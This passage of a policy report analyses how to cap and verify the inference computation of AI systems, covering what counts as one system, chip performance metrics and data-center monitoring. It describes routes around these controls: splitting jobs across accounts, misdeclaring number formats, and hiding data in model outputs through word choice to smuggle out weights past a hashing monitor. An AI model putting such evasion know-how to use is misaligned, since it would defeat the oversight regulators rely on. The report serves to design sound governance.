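The definition sets no minimum amount of influence. If two clusters each run at 8 × 10^19 FLOP/s and exchange one short message a day, they could count as a single system at 1.6 times the cap. Agents that read the web are linked even more loosely, because AI wrote many of the pages they read, possibly using pages by other AI systems. Applied literally, the definition would eventually connect most AI systems with web access. Exempting public text would solve this, but agents that can post online could then coordinate through public pages without counting as one system.

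Text can also pass from one copy to another through training. If a provider trains the next version of its chatbot on its users' chats, every new reply depends on all those chats. For the service with ten million simultaneous users, each day's computation is about 10^25 FLOP. Training daily on all the replies would use up the 10^27 limit on total computation in a little over three months. If regulators excluded training from the rate, the rate cap would not apply, even though users' chats would influence each other with a day's delay.

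A person can break any of these links by making a significant change, but it is hard to decide how much change is enough. Just choosing one attempt does not remove the computation used to produce it.

Counting the words a person writes would be a poor test of whether two swarms are one system. Suppose a swarm tests a million designs and finds one that works. If a scientist then types "use design 4,117" into a second swarm's instructions, those three words carry the entire value of the first swarm's search. Another scientist might read the same results and write three pages of instructions about a different idea. A better test would be whether the important content came from the person or from the AI, but that is a matter of judgment, and a company could try to get around it by employing people to paraphrase what its agents write.

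The rate cap could work without this rule. It covers only recent computation, so regulators could count everything that contributed to an output over the past hour, whether or not a person handled it along the way. A user's follow-up question would then not reset the count, but this would hardly matter because a chat uses so little computation. The rule would be harder to drop for the total cap, because without it the count would go back indefinitely.

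### Splitting one job across accounts and companies

An operator who wants more than the cap allows could divide the work so that each part looks like a separate system. Batch jobs are the easiest to divide. Someone who wants to search every widely used program for security flaws could open a thousand accounts with several AI companies and give each account a thousandth of the list. No company would see anything unusual. If a program then ranks the flaws, its output depends on the whole search, so the graph joins all the parts into one system. If nobody combines the results, the parts remain separate systems, even though one person ordered them.

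The program that combines the work may run where no data center can observe it. *AgBench* (2026) tests ways of dividing an agent's work between a cloud service and a small computer on the user's desk. In one, the agent on the desk leads and asks a cloud model for help when needed. Such an agent could also consult five cloud services, none of which would know about the others, and combine their work while doing negligible computation itself. Aguirre says his limits bind those who create or host models, not end users, so the user, the only party who knew about the whole system, would have no duty to report it.

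One possible answer is to make providers identify their customers. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, points out that this is harder for inference than for training. Training customers are usually large, identifiable and committed to long jobs, whereas inference arrives as a huge number of small requests, many written by programs. Ansari includes users who spread their queries over many false identities among the threats that governance has to handle. He rates twenty ways of monitoring, verifying or enforcing rules on inference and finds that commercial products already contain the technical basis for fifteen. But this holds only if the company running the model cooperates and its users are not very sophisticated. He considers none of the twenty adequate against a technically strong state that runs the model itself.

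Splitting a system has a drawback, because copies that cannot communicate cannot build on each other's work. *WybeCoder* (2026), which presents a system for writing programs and proving them correct, compares one team of agents with two independent copies of the team. Giving more computation to a single team was better up to about 1,200 calls to the model, whereas for an agent working alone, independent copies became better after about 22 calls. An operator who split a tightly connected team to avoid the cap would therefore lose some of its ability, but would lose nothing on work that already consists of independent pieces.

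### How existing laws define a model and a system

No law in force settles these questions. According to Ansari, the United Kingdom's emerging code for frontier AI bases its duties on the amount of computation used in training, as do the EU AI Act and President Biden's revoked executive order.

Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system with some degree of autonomy that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. A chat service with ten million users fits this definition, and so does a single agent. The article has no test for when two systems become one, but this matters little under the Act because most duties depend on how people use a system. The European Commission says that the Act does not define AI agents separately and that its rules for systems and models are sufficient to cover them.

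Recital 97 of the EU AI Act calls for a clear distinction between general-purpose models and systems, for the sake of legal certainty. The distinction has proved difficult to draw. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) finds that policy documents often define systems but rarely models, and that many definitions of a model merely refer back to systems.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a model as beginning with its large pretraining run, and count everything the provider later develops from that run as the same model. The guidelines are not legally binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. A rule like this would matter if regulators counted all copies of the same weights together, since a company could otherwise adjust the weights slightly and claim a second allowance.

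California took a different approach in Senate Bill 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024 and the governor vetoed. According to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a covered model would have become a distinct model if someone fine-tuned it with more than 3 × 10^25 FLOP, and otherwise remained a derivative of the original. This rule would make a rate cap for each model easy to evade. A cluster at the cap performs 3 × 10^25 operations in three and a half days, so its operator could spend that long fine-tuning a model and get a new one with its own allowance. California's later law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, adds the compute used for the developer's fine-tuning and other material changes to that of the original training run to determine whether a model exceeds 10^26 FLOP. Like the European rules, it covers only training.

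The European guidelines come closest to a compute causal graph, since they also ask which earlier computations contributed to a model. The two differ mainly in how far back they go:

| Computation | Compute causal graph | European Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning by the developer | Counts | Counts |
| Private AI-written training data, including samples a program rejected | Counts | Counts |
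| Public AI-written training data | Counts | Does not count |
| Training a larger model whose outputs teach a smaller one | Counts | Does not count |
| Experiments that contribute only through what people learned | Probably does not count | Does not count |
| Running the finished model for its users | Counts toward each output | Does not count |

The Commission leaves out public AI-written text because it may be impossible to distinguish from other public text. Aguirre's definition would probably need the same exception. The Commission also exempts using a larger model to train a smaller one, which is harder to defend if the aim is to limit capability, because the smaller model can gain much of the larger one's ability.

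### Rules against splitting in other fields

Lawmakers have dealt with splitting in other laws with thresholds. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and it is a crime to divide a deposit into smaller ones to avoid the report, even if the money is legal. Banks must also add up the cash transactions they know one person has made in a business day. An equivalent rule for AI would require providers to add up one customer's computation over a fixed period. That would catch the thousand accounts if providers knew who was behind them. The crime of splitting deposits depends on intent, so a similar offence would not have covered OpenAI's 1,200 agents, because OpenAI did not intend them to work together.

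American air pollution rules depend on the facts instead. When regulators decide whether a site needs a permit as a major source, they generally count separate installations as one if the installations belong to the same industry, stand on adjoining land and are under common control. Common control would be a useful test for AI because it would stop a company from avoiding a cap by dividing its agents among subsidiaries. California's 2025 law similarly includes the revenue of affiliated companies when determining which developers are large. By itself, though, common control would treat each popular chat service as one system, and location means little for agents that can coordinate from different continents.

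In tax cases, American courts can treat several formally separate steps as one transaction if they were parts of a single plan. A similar test for AI would count the ten million agents that follow one set of instructions and never report back as one system, which the causal graph fails to do. It would not count the chat service as one system, because its users have their own unrelated purposes.

The closest legal parallel to a swarm is a group of investors under US securities law. Anyone who acquires more than 5% of a listed American company's voting shares must disclose it, and investors who act together count as one person, even without a written agreement, because a court can infer an agreement from their conduct. A similar rule for agents would have treated the OpenAI group as one system from the time its members began to coordinate, whatever OpenAI had intended. But courts usually examine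 conduct long after the event, while a cap in FLOP/s has to work as the chips run, so regulators would need a way to detect coordination within hours.

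## Counting operations across number formats, sparsity and special chips

After regulators decide which copies of a model form one system, they have to count its operations. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues for regulating computing power partly because it "can be easily measured, reported, and verified". That is true of the number of chips in a building, but less so of FLOP/s. Nvidia's own ratings for a single H100 range from 60 trillion to almost 4,000 trillion operations per second, and all of them are correct.

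### Why one chip has several ratings

Most of the difference comes from the number format, the number of bits the chip uses for each number. A 16-bit number can take 65,536 values and a 4-bit number only 16, so the 4-bit number is a much rougher approximation. But it takes up less memory, and the chip needs less circuitry to multiply it. According to Nvidia's white paper on the H100's generation, 8-bit arithmetic runs twice as fast as 16-bit. Scientific simulations often need 64 bits, and at that precision the H100 performs only 60 trillion operations per second, the bottom of the range.

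Language models can run on low-precision numbers with little loss of accuracy. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA B200* reports that leading open models now come in 4-bit versions that are about as accurate as the 8-bit ones and generate nearly twice as many tokens per chip. The B200 has circuits for 4-bit arithmetic, which the H100 lacks.

Ratings also differ in how they treat sparsity, the presence of zeros among a model's weights. A chip can save time by skipping multiplications by zero. If two of every four weights are zero, Nvidia's recent chips process only the other two, but the "sparse" rating counts all four. The sparse rating is therefore usually double the dense one, which counts only the multiplications the chip performs. A model runs faster this way only if it has zeros in the right pattern, and most large language models don't.

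The H100 figures below come from Nvidia's data sheet, which prints the sparse ratings and explains in a footnote that the dense ones are half as high. The B200 figures come from Lenovo Press, which publishes technical guides to Lenovo's servers. The last two columns give the number of chips that add up to 10^18 FLOP/s:

| Chip and format | Dense rating (petaFLOP/s) | Sparse rating (petaFLOP/s) | Chips needed, dense | Chips needed, sparse |
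|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | 0.99 | 1.98 | 1,011 | 505 |
| H100, 8-bit | 1.98 | 3.96 | 505 | 253 |
| B200, 16-bit | 2.25 | 4.5 | 444 | 222 |
| B200, 8-bit | 4.5 | 9 | 222 | 111 |
| B200, 4-bit | 9 | 18 | 111 | 56 |

### 1,000 H100s or 100 B200s

Aguirre's 2025 note equates 10^18 FLOP/s with about 1,000 H100s or about 100 B200s. The H100 figure is right for dense 16-bit arithmetic, but the B200 figure is right only for 4-bit arithmetic or for 8-bit arithmetic with sparsity, which both give 111 chips. Reaching 10^18 FLOP/s in dense 16-bit arithmetic takes about 444 B200s, which would cost $22 million at the note's price instead of $5 million. The B200 is about 2.3 times as fast as the H100 in both 16-bit and 8-bit arithmetic, and the remaining factor of four in the note's comparison comes from the change of format.

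The running example's cap of 10^20 FLOP/s corresponds to 100,000 H100s or about 44,000 B200s, not 10,000. The B200s would cost around $2.2 billion, reasonably close to the $3 billion for the H100s.

In a note to the 2023 version of his essay, Aguirre warns that the performance of AI hardware can vary by a factor of ten or more depending on arithmetic precision and computer design. He considered counting the elementary logic steps inside the chip, which would be more fundamental, but manufacturers do not usually publish or benchmark them. He therefore chose 16-bit operations as his standard, the format used in the estimate of 2 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4's training, and wrote that someone should establish conversion factors for other formats. If the 2025 caps use the same standard, the B200 figure is a mistake. Otherwise, a company could run its chips at 4 bits and claim the looser reading, or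 a regulator could insist on the stricter one.

Like Aguirre, Ali and colleagues mix up formats, listing the H100's one petaFLOP/s as an 8-bit figure although Nvidia gives it for 16 bits. Nvidia also made an error in its *HGX B200 PCF Summary*, a document about the carbon footprint of a board with eight B200s. It lists the board's 32-bit speed as 600 petaFLOP/s, a thousand times the 600 teraFLOP/s on the product page.

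### Total Processing Performance

American export controls already have a conversion factor. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) sets out the measure that decides which AI chips need an export licence, called Total Processing Performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

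MacTOPS is the number of trillions of multiply-accumulate steps that the chip could in theory perform each second. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. The formula multiplies MacTOPS by 2 because the industry usually counts each step as two operations. Cadence, which makes chip-design software, points out that the same hardware can be advertised as performing one or two trillion operations per second, depending on whether its maker counts the addition.

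With the 2 included, TPP is simply the dense rating in teraFLOP/s multiplied by the number of bits:

| Chip | At 16 bits | At 8 bits | At 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 989.5 × 16 = 15,832 | 1,979 × 8 = 15,832 | No 4-bit circuits |
| B200 | 2,250 × 16 = 36,000 | 4,500 × 8 = 36,000 | 9,000 × 4 = 36,000 |

Each chip now has one value, and the B200's is again 2.3 times the H100's. Both values are far above 4,800, the level at which a data-center chip needs a licence regardless of its size.

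TPP is calculated from dense ratings. In a January rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) relaxed the review of exports to China for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and named Nvidia's H200 as an example. The H200 does arithmetic about as fast as the H100, so its dense rating gives a TPP of about 15,800. Its sparse rating would give more than 31,000, which is too high to qualify.

Dense ratings also show differences between chips that sparse ratings can hide. Nvidia gives boards with eight B200s and boards with eight of the newer B300s the same sparse 4-bit rating of 144 petaFLOP/s, but their dense ratings are 72 and 108. A cap that used sparse ratings would treat the two boards as equal, though the B300 board can do 50% more real multiplications per second. The B300's TPP still depends on the number format, at 54,000 for 4 bits and 36,000 for 16 bits. When the values differ, the export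 rule uses the highest.

TPP also has the advantage over FLOP/s of counting integer arithmetic. The H100 is equally fast with 8-bit integers and 8-bit floating-point numbers, and a model can run on either. If a law limited only floating-point operations, an operator could avoid the limit by switching to integers.

A cap of 10^20 FLOP/s at 16 bits equals 1.6 billion TPP. Whether a cap in TPP would be better depends on what the limit is for. TPP counts one 16-bit operation as four 4-bit ones, so an operator who moves a model from 16 bits to 4 may perform four times as many operations. A GPT-4-class model that could write 180 million tokens per second at 16 bits could then write about 710 million on the same chips, perhaps with nearly the same quality. A cap on the number of operations, whatever the format, would hold the model at 180 million. But regulators would then need to know which format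 the operator used at each moment, which is much harder to check than which chips the operator owns.

TPP therefore suits a limit on how much hardware one system may occupy. It is a poor measure of how many human-speed workers that hardware supports, and regulators would have to lower the limit as models became able to run with fewer bits. TPP also rates a chip's capacity, so it cannot replace measurement of the chip's actual computation.

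Regulators have revised such measures before. According to a report by NIST, the US standards agency, export rules in the 1980s already weighted a computer's speed by the number of bits it handled. The Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains that government departments had concluded by 2006 that the measure then in use, which counted operations on short numbers, no longer distinguished ordinary machines from supercomputers. The new measure counted only operations on numbers of 64 bits or more, which makes an H100 a 60 teraFLOP/s chip. When AI made short numbers important, regulators went back to weighting by bits.

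### Work that an operation count misses

Even with the format fixed, the number of operations can be a poor guide to what a system does.

A regulator who estimated the computation rate of a mixture-of-experts model such as GPT-4 from its total number of weights would get a figure more than six times too high, because each token uses only some of the weights. Counting the operations the chip performs avoids this error but leaves out what the model gains from having the other experts available, so two systems can run at the same FLOP/s while one draws on far more stored knowledge.

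Retrieval, in which a system looks up text in a database, widens the difference. If a database represents each of a billion passages as a list of 1,000 numbers, comparing a question with every passage takes about 2 × 10^12 FLOP, the same as writing four tokens with GPT-4. In practice, search programs use shortcuts that need far fewer operations, and much of their work is not floating-point arithmetic. A small model with a very good database could therefore answer questions that would otherwise require a much larger model, and the retrieval would add almost nothing to the operation count.

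Caching has a similar effect. An agent rereads its whole history at every step, and for a GPT-4-class model with a history of 100,000 tokens this would take about 5.6 × 10^16 FLOP each time. Operators avoid most of that work by caching the intermediate results and reading them back. A cached input token therefore takes almost no FLOP, but Aun, Liew and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Token-as-a-Utility* that, for a typical request to a small model, it still takes 64% as much chip time as a fresh one. Providers charge only 5% to 10% of the normal price for it.

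An operator can also cache answers computed in advance. A company could have its model work through thousands of likely situations over several months and store the answers, then look up the right one in a fraction of a second. If regulators averaged the computation rate over the past hour, they would count only the lookup.

Some chips have much faster memory than their arithmetic ratings suggest. Ali and colleagues list Groq's first chip at 188 teraFLOP/s for 16-bit numbers, about a fifth of the H100's rating, but its on-chip memory delivers data 24 times as fast as the H100's memory. Since memory speed limits how fast one copy can write, a cap in FLOP/s is least restrictive for the hardware that is best at running fast copies. Sparse ratings can cause the opposite error by overstating a chip's computation rate. Cerebras's claim of 1.25 × 10^17 FLOP/s per wafer is a sparse figure, so the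 23 wafers that might hold Kimi K2.6 would use less than the 3% of the cap that the rating implies.

Analog chips may not perform countable operations. In one common design, the chip stores each weight as the conductance of a component. A voltage represents the input, the resulting current represents the product, and currents that meet on a wire add up. Regulators could count the digital operations needed to get the same result, but they would have to decide how precise the analog result is. The export rule covers chips with "digital processing units", so a purely analog chip would seem to fall outside it. Most analog designs also contain some digital circuits, though, and their use for large language models is still mostly experimental.

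### A chip with the model wired in

The Canadian company Taalas builds chips that can each run only one model, because the weights are part of the circuit. Its first, the HC1, contains Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model that Meta released in 2024. heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon* reports the company's claim that the chip generates 17,000 tokens per second for one user. An H100 reading the same model from memory, at one byte per weight, could generate at most about 420 per second. The HC1 avoids this limit because it doesn't have to fetch its weights from memory.

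AMD, Nvidia's main rival in AI chips, has since bought the company. *AMD купила разработчика ИИ-чипов Taalas* (2026), a November report on the Russian technology site ixbt, puts the price at up to $2.9 billion, of which $1.4 billion depends on conditions. AMD plans to use the technology alongside its ordinary AI chips but has not said in which products or when. Changing the model requires a new chip, which takes about two months to make.

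A Llama model with 8 billion weights needs about 16 gigaFLOP per token, so 17,000 tokens per second takes about 2.7 × 10^14 FLOP/s, roughly a quarter of an H100's dense 16-bit rating. Willison (2026), in *Taalas serves Llama 3.1 8B at 17,000 tokens/second*, reports that the chip mixes 3-bit and 6-bit weights, which gives a TPP between about 800 and 1,600, at most a tenth of the H100's. The official TPP could be higher, because the export rule uses the theoretical peak and this calculation uses the chip's reported output. It would have to be about three times the top of this range to reach 4,800.

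Even the equivalent figure is partly a convention. A circuit that always multiplies by the same weight can be much simpler than a general multiplier, and its designer may replace the multiplication with a few additions. Regulators could avoid the question by counting tokens and multiplying by the FLOP an ordinary chip would need per token. This works unusually well for a wired-in model because the operator can't swap it for another. One small exception is that users can add low-rank adapters, small sets of extra weights that adjust the model's behavior, according to the electronics news site CNX Software (2026).

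Wired-in chips may be easier to regulate in other ways, since an inspector who has tested the model once knows what every copy of the chip can do. They also currently contain only small models. GPT-4's weights would fill about 225 chips like the HC1.

### Tokens, energy and other units

FLOP/s is not the only possible unit. Keep the Future Human leaves open whether a governor should license inference "in time, or FLOPs, or possibly tokens". The alternatives differ mainly in how an operator could do more work without exceeding the limit:

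| Unit | How an operator could get around it | How hard this is |
|---|---|---|
| Operations in any format | Quote the most favorable format, or switch to integers | Easy unless the law fixes the rules |
| Total Processing Performance | Use fewer bits per number | Easy, up to the point where quality suffers |
| Tokens | Use longer tokens, or hide some of them | Easy |
| Energy | Buy more efficient chips | Expensive, but legal |
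| Memory bandwidth | Buy chips that hold the weights themselves | Expensive, but legal |
| Chip-hours | Buy faster chips, or hide some | Buying is easy; hiding is hard if regulators register every chip |

Tokens are the most familiar unit because companies already sell them. Aun and colleagues cite official Chinese figures of more than 140 trillion tokens a day by March 2026, up from about 100 billion in early 2024. Chinese mobile operators now sell monthly token allowances much as they sell data.

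However, the amount of text and computation per token varies. Each developer splits text differently, and the same text can take up to fifteen times as many tokens in one language as in another. The computation per token depends on the model and on the length of the text before it. Customers cannot see a model's hidden reasoning, so they cannot easily tell when a provider overstates the token count. Under a cap, an operator would instead gain by reporting too few tokens or by training a model whose tokens each cover more text.

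Aun and colleagues propose a common unit, based on the work of writing one token with Llama 3.1 8B under fixed conditions. Published coefficients convert requests to any other model into this unit. In a simulation based on measurements from three workstation chips, charging by plain token counts mispriced customers by a factor of 7.4, and the new unit reduced this to 2.4. Adjusting afterwards for how many requests had shared the chip reduced it to 1.06. The measurements are small-scale, and the coefficients would need an independent check if operators had a reason to set them low.

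They also prove that no meter for individual requests can meet three conditions at once: the charges for separate requests add up to the charge for all of them, a request's charge does not depend on who else is using the chip, and the charges exactly match the resources used. The proof compares two ways of serving the same requests. In the earlier example, a model with 70 gigabytes of weights serves 32 users, each with a 1.6-gigabyte cache. Serving all 32 together requires reading the weights and every cache once per round of tokens, about 121 gigabytes. Serving them one at a time requires reading the weights 32 times, which brings the total to about 2,290 gigabytes. A meter that meets the first two conditions must charge the same in both cases, although the second uses 19 times as much memory traffic.

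FLOP meet the first two conditions but fail the third, because the arithmetic is the same either way. That is acceptable for a cap, which doesn't need to recover anyone's costs.

A building's total energy use is hard to falsify, since the electricity supplier has its own meter. But chips do more computation per unit of energy every year. At maximum power, 100,000 H100s draw 70 megawatts and the 44,000 B200s that match their computation rate draw 44, so a 70-megawatt limit would have allowed 1.6 times as much computation after one chip generation. CNX Software reports that the HC1 uses a tenth of the power of a Cerebras chip and runs about ten times as fast, which would loosen the limit far more if the claims hold for large models. Energy is also difficult to divide among systems that share chips. Aun and colleagues' estimates of customers' energy use were wrong by up to 70.5% when they assumed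 that a fixed number of requests always shared the chip, compared with 9% when they used the actual number.

Energy is more useful as a check on reported FLOP. Keep the Future Human proposes that companies add estimates of the energy and money spent on each output to their FLOP reports. If a company reported 10^18 FLOP/s from a site that drew 70 megawatts, inspectors would know to look for the 99% of computation missing from the report.

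Memory bandwidth is the best guide to how fast a single copy can run. The January 2026 export rule caps it at 6,500 gigabytes per second, in addition to limiting TPP. But according to JD Supra, the rule counts only traffic between the chip and separate memory chips. Groq's and Cerebras's chips read their weights from on-chip memory, and the HC1 doesn't read them at all, so a cap measured this way would miss the hardware that makes agents fastest.

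Chip-hours, weighted by each chip's TPP, are probably the hardest unit to game, because an inspector can count chips and elapsed time is difficult to dispute. They work well when a cluster runs only one system. On shared chips, the proof by Aun and colleagues becomes a practical problem, because somebody has to decide which system's total includes the time spent reading the weights. An operator could run a swarm of agents in the same batches as a popular chat service and assign most of that time to the chat customers.

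## Measuring computation rate at data centers

After regulators choose a unit, they have to measure how fast a data center computes. A chip's peak throughput is the number of operations per second it could perform according to its specification, and its achieved throughput is the number it performs on a real workload. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 need about 7.4 × 10^10 FLOP per token, since they use 37 billion weights for each token. An H100 that generates 2,000 tokens per second with such a model achieves 1.5 × 10^14 FLOP/s, about 15% of its 16-bit peak of 9.9 × 10^14. Most of its arithmetic capacity goes unused while it waits for data.

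A cap of 10^20 FLOP/s therefore allows very different numbers of chips, depending on which speed it limits:

| What the cap counts | FLOP/s counted per H100 | H100s allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Peak throughput | 9.9 × 10^14 | About 100,000 |
| Achieved throughput at 30% of peak | 3 × 10^14 | 340,000 |
| Achieved throughput at 15% of peak, as in the example | 1.5 × 10^14 | 680,000 |
| Achieved throughput at 5% of peak | 5 × 10^13 | 2 million |
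| Achieved throughput with one user per chip | 7 × 10^12 | 15 million |

The 5% and 30% are the ends of the range Epoch AI assumes for chips that serve models. The last row uses the earlier example of a model with 70 billion weights writing 48 tokens per second for a single user.

Keep the Future Human defines the inference rate by achieved throughput, since it counts the computation that produces an output. But its requirement for a governor's permission is based on peak throughput, since it applies to clusters "capable of" 10^18 FLOP/s.

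A cap on peak throughput is much easier to check, because an inspector only has to count chips. It is also stricter than it looks, since a chat service with 100,000 H100s would already be at the limit while using only 15% of their peak throughput. A cap on achieved throughput avoids this but leaves the operator with unused capacity, which a change of software could bring into use. For example, if 680,000 chips working at 15% of peak switched to work that used 40%, they would run at 2.7 × 10^20 FLOP/s.

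### Over how long to average

Achieved throughput varies from moment to moment, so a cap on it needs an averaging window. Aguirre's definition divides by the time between outputs, which can be a hundredth of a second if an output is a token. Suppose a company has a million H100s that work at 30% of peak for ten minutes and then stand idle for the rest of the day:

| Averaging window | Highest average rate | Result under a cap of 10^20 FLOP/s |
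|---|---|---|
| One second | 3 × 10^20 | Three times the cap |
| 15 minutes | 2 × 10^20 | Twice the cap |
| One hour | 5 × 10^19 | Complies |
| One day | 2 × 10^18 | Complies |

In those ten minutes, a model that needs 7.4 × 10^10 FLOP per token could process about 2.4 trillion tokens. At 500,000 tokens per workday, that is nearly five million workdays, finished before people could organize a response. A daily average of the computation rate would not show this burst.

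Very short windows also have a drawback, because customers do not send requests evenly. Du, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Energy Flexibility*, replayed three 15-minute stretches of recorded traffic to chips running a small language model. When the average load was 90% of what the chips could handle, the chips answered quickly enough in all three. At 95%, they were too slow in one. An operator who had to stay under a cap every second would similarly have to aim well below it.

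Such fluctuations can average out over 15 minutes. When Du and colleagues kept one chip fully loaded with varied prompts for three 15-minute runs, its output differed between runs by only about 0.1%. The test left out the changes in demand that a real service faces, so it shows only that differences between prompts even out. Still, 15 minutes seems a reasonable compromise for a cap on achieved throughput, long enough to smooth out ordinary variation and short enough to detect the burst in the table.

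### Declared chips and electricity

The simplest way to put an upper limit on a site's computation rate is to list its chips and add up their rated speeds. No workload can exceed this total, so if it is below the cap, no other measurement is needed there. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) includes the amount and location of computing power among the things inspectors can verify now or soon. The limit is correct only if the list is complete and identifies each chip correctly, so a dishonest operator would leave chips off or describe them as a slower model.

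For larger sites, inspectors can add a power meter. In *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles*, Vercellino, Willard and colleagues (2026) recorded the power of H100 servers every tenth of a second at the National Laboratory of the Rockies in Colorado. Each server has four H100s and two ordinary processors, with a combined rating of 3,520 watts, and draws about 420 watts when idle. By these figures, 100,000 H100s and their processors would draw about 10 megawatts when idle, compared with a combined rating of 88 megawatts, so a meter can easily tell a busy site from an idle one.

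A power meter is much worse for distinguishing a busy site from a busier one. When a server ran a model with 70 billion weights, its power draw rose quickly with the request rate and levelled off at 2.8 to 2.9 kilowatts before the rate reached 100 requests per second. Its output kept rising until the rate approached 1,000 requests per second. Two sites could therefore draw the same power while one generated considerably more text.

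An inspector can also misjudge from a site's power draw how many servers are working. Vercellino and colleagues used their measurements to simulate a year at two data centers. Even when every server was occupied, a site that trained and fine-tuned models drew at most 73% of its rated power, and a site that served models drew at most 80%. An inspector who expected a full site to draw its rated power would wrongly conclude that at least a fifth of the servers were idle. A dishonest operator could also claim that idle servers explain a low reading when every server is in use.

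The number format also affects energy use. Du and colleagues gave the same prompts to 16-bit and 8-bit versions of a model with 70 billion weights. At the chips' default settings, the 8-bit version used 42% less energy than the 16-bit version. When they also lowered the chips' clock speed, the 8-bit version used 61% less than the 16-bit version at default settings. An operator who declared the 16-bit version at default settings but secretly ran the 8-bit version at the lower clock speed could do about 2.6 times as much work with the same electricity.

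For a known model on known hardware, though, energy use is a good guide to output. A model with 8 billion weights on one A100 used 0.145 joules for each token it wrote, after Du and colleagues subtracted idle power, and this barely changed between runs. But the chip also read about 4.7 tokens for each one it wrote. Its throughput was 2.3 × 10^13 FLOP/s, or 7% of peak, counting only the tokens it wrote. Including the tokens it read raises this to 1.3 × 10^14 FLOP/s, or about 40% of peak, assuming that it processed every prompt from scratch. Regulators who estimate the rate from the text that customers receive would therefore miss most of the computation.

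### Counters inside the chips

Operators can also take readings from the chips themselves. Nvidia's management software gives each chip's power draw to within about 5%, and the H100 readings above came from it. The software's best-known utilization figure shows only the share of time in which any program was running on the chip, so a chip that spends nearly all its time waiting for memory can show 100%.

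More detailed counters record the share of time a chip's matrix circuits are active. Multiplying that share by the peak speed gives an estimate of achieved throughput, which is too high if the circuits are only partly full or if the program uses a slower number format than the regulator assumes. A larger problem is that the readings pass through computers the operator controls, so the operator could change the software that collects them or leave some chips out of the reports. Inspectors could trust the readings more if the chips signed them, which depends on security features in the hardware.

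### Fingerprinting everything that enters and leaves

Measurements outside the operator's computers avoid this problem. Cankaya and colleagues propose recording all traffic between a data center and the outside world as hashes, which are short strings that identify data but cannot be turned back into it. A device on the cables computes a hash of each stretch of data, and the verifier receives only the hashes. The operator keeps the original data and may later have to produce the data that matches a particular hash. A program in a secure facility then repeats the computation and checks that it gives the same output.

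Neither side has to trust the other's chips. Passive splitters in the optical fibers give each side a copy of what the other's equipment sends, so the operator can check that only hashes leave for the verifier. Some parts of the traffic, such as arbitrary connection numbers, could carry secret messages, so the device replaces them with random values that both sides generate together. It also releases the data on a fixed schedule, because the operator could otherwise send a message through the timing.

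Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a year's output from an example data center with 100,000 chips would require the verifier to store 200 petabytes of hashes and the operator to store 1,260 petabytes of text. This assumes that the center sends every token in its own 200-byte package and that the device hashes each package separately. Hard drives for the text would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the data center's cost. Putting several tokens in each package and compressing the text would cut the storage by orders of magnitude.

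The design detects secret results on their way out but doesn't prevent the computation behind them. An operator could also hide information in the model's ordinary answers by choosing between words that are almost equally likely. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that about 0.1 bits per token could get past a check that tolerates rounding differences. At that rate, a cluster of 200,000 chips could leak 40 megabits per second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. Nobody has yet built and tested the whole device, and it only works if guards make sure that no other cable or transmitter carries data out of the building.

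Traffic across a data center's boundary is also an indirect guide to its computation rate, because a swarm of agents could exchange millions of messages inside the building and send out one page of conclusions. Recorders on the cables between the chips would capture more of this activity, and Cankaya and colleagues suggest them as an additional layer. With recorders only at the boundary, verifiers would have to infer the rate from declared work.

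### Recomputing a sample of outputs

A check that tolerates no rounding differences would close most of the gap in the model's answers. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. In a format that keeps three digits, adding 0.4 to 100 twice gives 100, because each sum rounds back down, but adding the two 0.4s together first gives 0.8, and the total rounds to 101. A chip adds thousands of numbers in parallel, in an order that depends on its design, its software and the number of texts in the batch. Auditors who repeat a computation have therefore usually accepted approximate matches, so an operator can hide some extra work, such as undeclared users in a batch.

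*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) found that these differences are mostly predictable. Repeated runs gave identical results, down to the last bit, when they used the same type of chip, software, number format and division of the model among chips. Some software for compressed models was an exception, because the order of its additions depended on which part of the chip finished first. Cankaya also wrote a program that runs on ordinary processors and imitates the rounding of four types of Nvidia chip. In one test, it correctly predicted all 71 million intermediate values.

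The operator would have to record the type of chip, the exact weights, the software versions and the layout, all of which rarely change. Only the batch size changes constantly, and it is a single whole number each time the model runs. The operator would also store a hash of one of the model's last intermediate results, which the auditor would try to reproduce. Keeping these records adds almost no overhead and does not slow the service down.

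The auditor needs to check only a small sample. If a fraction p of the records is false, the chance that k random checks find at least one false record is

1 − (1 − p)^k

An auditor who makes 3,200 checks has a 96% chance of catching an operator who falsifies one record in a thousand, however many records there are. These checks take 3.8 × 10^18 FLOP for a model with 100 billion active weights and requests of 6,000 tokens each. A system at the cap can do that in about 0.04 seconds.

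Cankaya calculates that three large server processors could do this daily, and that about 275 would be needed if the auditor made ten times as many checks on requests of 100,000 tokens each. The second figure seems to omit the allowance for imperfect use of the processors that the first includes, and adding it gives about 460. He adds that imitating the rounding would take at least ten times as much computation, so an auditor might need from 30 to nearly 5,000 processors, which is still far less hardware than a data center with 100,000 AI chips.

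An auditor who trusts the records can estimate the computation rate from the token counts and timestamps, counting two operations per active weight for each token. This estimate omits much of the work of relating each token to earlier text. In a standard model, the omitted work equals the counted work when the text is about three times as long as the model's internal width, which for a large model might mean a text of 20,000 tokens. For an agent that works with 100,000 tokens, the true rate could be several times higher than the estimate, unless its model uses one of the newer designs that skip part of this work.

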